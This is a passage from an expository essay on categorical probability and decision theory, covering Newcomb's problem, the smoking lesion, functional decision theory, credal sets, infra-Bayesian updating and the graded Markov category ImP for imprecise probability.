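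These are real additions to categorical probability, because the construction covers settings where comparison alone is useless. But FinStoch already had everything needed to calculate the answer to Newcomb's problem. The constraint is equivalent to calculating whether the prediction matches the action and observing "yes", so by the main theorem the answer is a conditional in FinStoch.

### Other problems

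The 2023 and 2024 papers solve several more puzzles:

| Problem | Answer |
|---|---|
| Monty Hall: a host who knows where the prize is opens an empty door that the player didn't pick | Switching wins with probability 2/3 |
| Monty Fall: the host slips and opens a door by accident, and it is empty | Switching wins with probability 1/2 |
| Sailor's Child: a fair coin decides whether a sailor has one child, in a random one of two ports, or one in each | A child is the only one with probability 1/3 |
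| Death in Damascus: fleeing costs 1, escaping Death earns 1000, and Death predicts perfectly | Stay, because fleeing only adds the cost |
| The same, but the merchant can toss a coin that Death can't predict | Toss the coin, for an average of 499.5 |

(The 2023 paper prints 445.5 for the last case, but its payoffs give 499.5.)

Di Lavore and colleagues conclude from their examples that "proper formalisation dispels confusion". The first two rows support this conclusion. The problems sound alike, but only one program has a line for how the host chooses a door, which makes it easy to see why the answers differ.

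The Sailor's Child is a harder test. The answer is 1/3 if the program includes a line in which the child observes that the sailor had a child in this port, and 1/2 if it doesn't. The puzzle is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, where philosophers disagree about whether an agent's own existence at a given place or time counts as evidence. Writing the puzzle as a program locates the disagreement in that line, but the modeller still has to decide whether to include it.

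The same issue affects evidential decision theory itself. Di Lavore and Román find that an evidential reasoner still takes one box when both boxes are transparent, because their rule conditions on the action but not on what the agent has seen. If we also condition on seeing the million, and the predictor makes even rare mistakes, one box is worth 1000 thousand and both are worth 1001 thousand, so the agent takes both. If the predictor is perfect, taking both boxes after seeing the million has probability 0, and normalisation gives no answer.

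Something similar happens in the smoking lesion problem, where a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. Smoking is worth 1 and cancer costs 1000. Suppose half of people have the gene, they all get cancer and nobody else does, and 80% of them smoke compared with 20% of the others:

```
                 evidential     causal
 smoke              −799         −499
 don't smoke        −200         −500
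```

Di Lavore and Román conclude that an evidential reasoner refrains from smoking and a causal one smokes, and count this as a case where causal decision theory does better. But in their model the gene affects smoking only through the desire to smoke, which the agent can feel. If we condition on that desire, smoking gives no further evidence of the gene, and an evidential reasoner smokes too. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence. The calculus makes evidential reasoning mechanical once the observations are listed, but these two examples show how much the answer depends on which observations are listed.

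### Causal reasoning in the same language

Di Lavore and Román leave a full comparison of decision theories to later work. Applying diagram surgery to their model of Newcomb's problem does not give the causal answer. If we replace the agent's box in the diagram with the fixed choice "one", the comparator still forces the prediction to match. After normalisation, surgery gives 1000 for one box and 1 for both, the same as the evidential calculation. A causal reasoner needs to know why the action and prediction agree, but the constraint specifies only that they do.

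A common cause supplies the missing information, and an ordinary Markov category is enough to express it:

```
                    ┌──[ a ]── action ───────┐
 [ disposition ]────●                    [ payoff ]── utility
                    └──[ b ]── prediction ───┘
```

Suppose half of agents are disposed to take one box, the action a follows the disposition, and the prediction b matches it 90% of the time. Conditioning on the action, as evidential decision theory does, gives expected payoffs of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Removing a from the diagram and setting the action directly, as causal decision theory does, gives 500,000 and 501,000. The two theories use the same model but differ on which calculation should guide the choice, and no equation between diagrams can settle that.

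Di Lavore and colleagues write that a naive formalisation that ignores statistical correlations is generally thought to give the wrong answer. But a causal reasoner doesn't ignore the correlation. They accept the 90% figure and deny that it is a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

Causal decision theory has had some categorical treatment. Román's thesis, *Monoidal Context Theory* (2024), gives both solutions of Newcomb's problem in diagrams. The causal solution assumes that no process can fail, while the evidential one lets the predictor fail when its prediction doesn't match the agent's choice. Other work provides tools for going further. Jacobs and colleagues carry out inference and causal reasoning with subdistributions, which the Newcomb solution also uses. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) expresses some interventions within the diagram language,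 whereas earlier work defined them as external operations on diagrams. But nobody seems to have developed a causal counterpart as systematic as the evidential calculus.

Claiming that one theory is better than another also requires a standard of performance, which Sjölander complains that authors often leave undefined. Sjölander proposes using the average payoff if an intervention made a whole population follow a given theory, and proves that, under certain assumptions, the best theory by this standard is a new one, "personal decision theory", in which agents maximise a model of their own counterfactual payoff. In Newcomb's problem, such a standard would have to specify when the intervention happens. People who take one box end up richer if they adopt the theory before the predictor examines them, but taking both boxes earns $1,000 more if they adopt it afterwards.

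### The same box twice

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, is a third option and belongs to a family often called logical decision theories. An agent asks what would follow if their decision procedure gave a different output everywhere it runs, including inside a predictor that simulates them. No categorical treatment seems to exist, but string diagrams suggest a way to begin, because they allow the same box to appear more than once:

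```
 [ d ]── action ───────┐
                   [ payoff ]── utility
 [ d ]── prediction ───┘
```

A causal model assigns the same kernel to every occurrence of d, so changing that kernel from "both" to "one" changes the action and the prediction together and raises the payoff from 1 to 1000. Surgery on the upper box alone, which is the causal calculation, leaves the prediction unchanged. The simulation can be perfect only if d is deterministic.

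The diagram makes the difference between the two theories clear, but it assumes that the predictor contains a copy of d, which is the hardest part to decide. A predictor that is right 90% of the time might simulate the agent roughly, or might just know how people with similar histories have chosen. Functional decision theory needs an account of when two physically different processes count as the same procedure. A free Markov category cannot supply one, because whoever draws the diagram chooses which boxes share a label.

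## Agents that believe a set of distributions

Sometimes no single probability distribution fits people's choices. Suppose a third of the 90 balls in an urn are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on green or blue. A single distribution that fit this preference would have to give green and blue each a probability below 1/3, but together they have a probability of 2/3. In *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) represent such uncertainty with a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member. For the urn, the credal set contains every distribution that gives red 1/3 and divides the other 2/3 between green and blue. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 under all of them, while a bet on green has no chance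 of winning under some.

Uncertainty that people can't assign probabilities to is often called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. A common rule for choosing under it is to pick the option with the highest worst-case expected utility. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), this rule follows from natural axioms about preferences.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

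Agent foundations has a further reason to use credal sets. Bayesian learning has its strongest guarantees when one of the agent's hypotheses is true, but the agent is part of the world it is learning about. Vanessa Kosoy argued in a 2021 interview for AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that an agent has to be more complex than the hypotheses it works with, so it is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls an environment non-realizable if the agent does not or cannot consider it possible at the start. We saw an example of what can go wrong when the counter received alternating heads and tails and became nearly sure that it was watching independent tosses of a fair coin.

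With a credal set, a hypothesis can leave out whatever the agent can't model. For example, "Tails always follows heads, and anything can follow tails" would have been true of the alternating device. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes a similar kind of hypothesis. For each state, it specifies one recommended action and a lower bound on the expected sum of the reward and some function of the next state. It allows any distribution for every other action. Such a hypothesis can be true of a world far more complicated than the agent.

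Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this idea into infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making. They first presented it in 2020, under the usernames Vanessa and Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The agent evaluates each hypothesis by its worst case, but it can still have an ordinary prior over many hypotheses. It can learn a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on a disaster's probability, so it doesn't have to guard against every conceivable disaster.

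### An update that remembers the plan

Credal sets alone cause trouble when the agent learns something. Suppose someone draws a ball from the urn and tells the agent whether it is blue. If it is, the agent wins 1. If not, the agent bets on red or green and wins 1 if the bet is right. The worst-case values of the two bets are:

```

red     green
 planning before the draw                 1/3      2/3
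 after conditioning each distribution     1/3       0
 after the infra-Bayesian update          1/3      2/3
```

In advance, planning to bet on green is better, because green and blue together have a probability of exactly 2/3. But once the agent hears "not blue" and conditions every distribution in the set, there may be no green balls, so it abandons its plan and bets on red.

Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by replacing distributions with a-measures. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defines an a-measure as a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, which together give a payoff f the value λ·E[f] + b. After an observation, the agent keeps the part of the distribution that fits the observation and adds to b the expected payoff from the cases it has ruled out.

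If green has probability g, the offset after "not blue" is 2/3 − g, which is what the blue balls would have contributed. Betting on red is then worth 1/3 + (2/3 − g), which is 1/3 in the worst case, when g = 2/3. Betting on green is worth g + (2/3 − g) = 2/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. In general the agent also rescales the values afterwards, but that changes nothing here. When the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

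Aryal and colleagues built an agent that updates this way, for decision problems in which the environment has no changing state. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case regret (its shortfall from the best policy) was lower than that of classical learning agents. It also found the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem, which they modeled as an environment that responds to the agent's policy.

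### A coin and a card

Larger models need a rule for combining such beliefs. Suppose someone writes 0 or 1 on a card, and we know nothing about how they choose. Someone else tosses a fair coin with 0 on one side and 1 on the other. If the writer sees the coin first, the chance that card and coin match could be anything from 0 to 1:

```
 card if coin is 0    card if coin is 1    chance of a match
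        0                    0                   1/2
        0                    1                    1
        1                    0                    0
        1                    1                   1/2
```

If the writer finishes before the toss, the chance is exactly 1/2, whatever is on the card.

These are two different situations, but the usual way of combining credal sets can give both answers for a single model, depending on the order of calculation. This method is an example of a monad, which specifies what an uncertain outcome is, here a credal set, and how to feed one into another uncertain process. In the convex-set version, we choose any distribution that the next process allows for each result so far, and collect all the possibilities. If we calculate the coin first, we can choose a different distribution for the card after each face, even though the card's process takes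 no input from the coin. If we calculate the card first, the coin is fair whatever the card is.

A monad is commutative if two processes that don't use each other's outputs give the same result in either order. The convex-set monad fails this test. In a Markov category, the order can't matter, because a diagram of two unconnected boxes doesn't have one:

```
 [ coin ]─────────┐
              [ compare ]──── match?
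 [ card ]─────────┘
```

Probability and possibility each give a Markov category (FinStoch and Rel+ are the finite examples), but this way of combining them does not. Lynch considers other ways to form a joint belief in *Compositional imprecise probability* (2024). One allows only independent combinations. But if two unknown bits could both be 0 or both be 1, convexity also requires an equal mixture of these cases, in which the bits are random but always agree, so they aren't independent. Another allows every joint distribution with the right marginals, but then two fair coins might always match. Lynch finds several of these options useful, though none meets all the conditions for a Markov category.

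Declaring that order doesn't matter is worse. "Match" is a completely unknown bit if we calculate the coin first, but a fair coin if we calculate the card first. Equating the two would make complete ignorance the same as a probability of 1/2, and Knightian uncertainty would disappear. Liell-Cock and Staton (2025) give an algebraic version of this argument in *Compositional Imprecise Probability*. They also note that the failure of commutativity apparently contradicts a lemma published in 2008, so the issue had been easy to miss.

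### Naming the unknowns

They solve this by naming every unknown choice and treating it as an extra input. A process from X to Y becomes an ordinary kernel that takes X and the named unknowns and gives a distribution over Y. The process's grade records which unknowns it uses. Joining two processes combines their lists of names.

If the card has one name, k, the chance of a match is 1/2 whether k is 0 or 1, and the order of calculation doesn't matter. If the writer can see the coin, we need two names, one for the card written after each face of the coin. The four rows of the table above are the four settings of these names. We get a credal set back by allowing every probability distribution over the settings.

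The resulting structure, ImP, is a graded Markov category. We can copy and discard values in it, and run unconnected processes in either order. If both branches of an if-then-else begin with the same process, we can also move that process in front of the "if". Without names, this last rule causes confusion, because "look at the card after either face" could involve one card or two. Liell-Cock and Staton show that no language without names can obey all these rules and still distinguish one card from two.

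The first of the paper's two main theorems is that composing processes in ImP and then calculating the credal set never gives a larger set than composing the credal sets directly. For one card, composing in ImP first gives a probability of exactly 1/2 instead of the whole range from 0 to 1. This tighter bound is correct only if the writer can't see the coin, so the modeller still has to choose the names correctly.

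The second theorem is that ImP is maximal, meaning that treating any more of its processes as equal would either equate different credal sets or break the rules of composition. For example, ImP distinguishes a process that outputs k from one that outputs 1 − k, even though they have the same credal set, since either output could have any distribution. Suppose we toss a fair coin and report the process's output after heads and k itself after tails. When k = 0, using the first process gives "output 0" or "k is 0" with equal probability, while using the second gives "output 1" or "k is 0". These larger processes have different credal sets, so the original two cannot be treated as equal. The proof uses the same method for any pair of different processes.

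### What the names cost

An agent in this framework needs to remember more than a credal set, because the set doesn't record which unknowns the agent's beliefs share. The number of names for these unknowns can also grow quickly. If an unknown bit may depend on three earlier coin tosses, it needs a separate name for each of the eight possible sequences, and the eight named bits have 256 possible settings. An environment that can react to everything an agent has done would need far more names.

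The 2025 paper covers only finite outcomes and leaves open how to handle programs that may run for an unlimited number of steps. It also allows each unknown to be used only once, so an agent can't draw repeatedly from the same urn to learn what it contains. This is a serious gap for infra-Bayesianism, which is largely a theory of learning. In robust bandit problems, for example, an agent chooses repeatedly among several options and has to learn the right credal set from the results.

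Liell-Cock and Staton's 2026 paper turns the theory into a working programming language. In one example, a robot makes two moves, each of which succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The program tries every combination of the lowest and highest probabilities and finds that both moves succeed with probability between 0.36 and 0.81. The number of combinations doubles with each additional unknown probability, and exact bounds are computationally hard in general, so the language also offers faster methods that can miss the true bounds or give wider ones.

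The language updates on an observation by conditioning each setting separately, which is the rule in the middle row of the urn table. An agent that used this rule would abandon its plan to bet on green. Naming the unknowns fixes the problem of order, but it doesn't supply the offsets that infra-Bayesian agents use to stay consistent over time.

*Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* draws the unknowns as a separate kind of wire. For a version of ImP with two-valued variables, it gives a complete set of equations, so two diagrams describe the same process exactly when the equations can turn one into the other.

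### Kosoy's dashed arrows

Infra-Bayesian researchers had already dealt with the question of order in their own notation. An infrakernel is a process that gives a credal set for each input. Kosoy devised diagrams for combining infrakernels and wrote them up at the Topos Institute's workshop in January 2023. A solid arrow carries one infrakernel's output to another's input. A dashed arrow carries no input, but it requires the second infrakernel's output to stay within its credal set even when we know the value at the start of the arrow.

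This is enough to separate the two situations with the card:

| Dashed arrow | What the diagram requires | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| None | The coin is fair on average | 0 to 1 |
| From coin to card | The coin is fair on average, and the card can be anything after either face | 0 to 1 |
| From card to coin | The coin is fair whatever is on the card | 1/2 |

Kosoy thought there was probably a natural category-theoretic way to understand the notation, but didn't know what it was. ImP looks like a plausible candidate when the sets are finite. The last row corresponds to a card with one name, and the row above it to a card with two names. Nobody seems to have checked whether the two notations always agree.

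Infra-Bayesian logic uses categories more directly. Kosoy proposed it as a language for hypotheses, partly so that agents could give simpler hypotheses more weight, and researchers in the SERI MATS training programme worked out the details. Its types form a category, and a model is a functor that interprets each statement about a type as something like a credal set. "And" becomes the intersection of two sets, and "or" becomes the smallest convex set containing both. The researchers looked for a category in which all the logic's operations exist and are continuous, but every candidate they tried for the full logic failed. A weaker version, without statements about statements, works for finite sets.

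They also found that a joint belief doesn't always split into a marginal and a conditional. Suppose we believe that someone wrote the card before the toss. The marginal for the coin is fair, and after either face the card could be anything. If we recombine the two, the card can depend on the coin, and the chance of a match again ranges from 0 to 1. So the identity "joint = conditional · marginal", which much of the earlier theory relies on, fails for credal sets.

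### Whether tossing a coin helps

The order matters to any agent that might randomise. Suppose an agent wins 1 for guessing the card. Any fixed guess could be certain to lose. If the agent guesses by tossing a coin, it wins with probability 1/2 if the writer can't see the coin, but may again be certain to lose if the writer can. In Death in Damascus, tossing a coin likewise helped the merchant only because Death couldn't predict it. Infra-Bayesian theory often treats policies as deterministic and random number generators as part of the environment, so that hypotheses can cover generators that the environment influences.

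Researchers in agent foundations therefore had to face this problem anyway, and Kosoy's dashed arrows suggest that they had done so before the categorical solution appeared. Liell-Cock and Staton show that no better rule for combining credal sets would have removed the problem, and that their names keep only the necessary distinctions. Their result doesn't determine whether the writer can see the coin, which is still an empirical question.

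These researchers know each other's work. Liell-Cock and Staton thank Kosoy and Appel for discussions, and Lynch treats infra-Bayesianism and imprecise probability as one subject. The *Safeguarded AI* programme of ARIA, a UK government research agency, funds a project led by Kosoy and also supported Liell-Cock and Staton's 2025 paper. *A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks* (Aambø, 2026) proposes a general definition meant to cover several theories of imprecise probability. But no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to put infra-Bayesianism itself into the graded framework. Doing so would require unknowns that an agent can learn about over time, offsets, and a manageable way to name everything that might depend on the agent's past actions.
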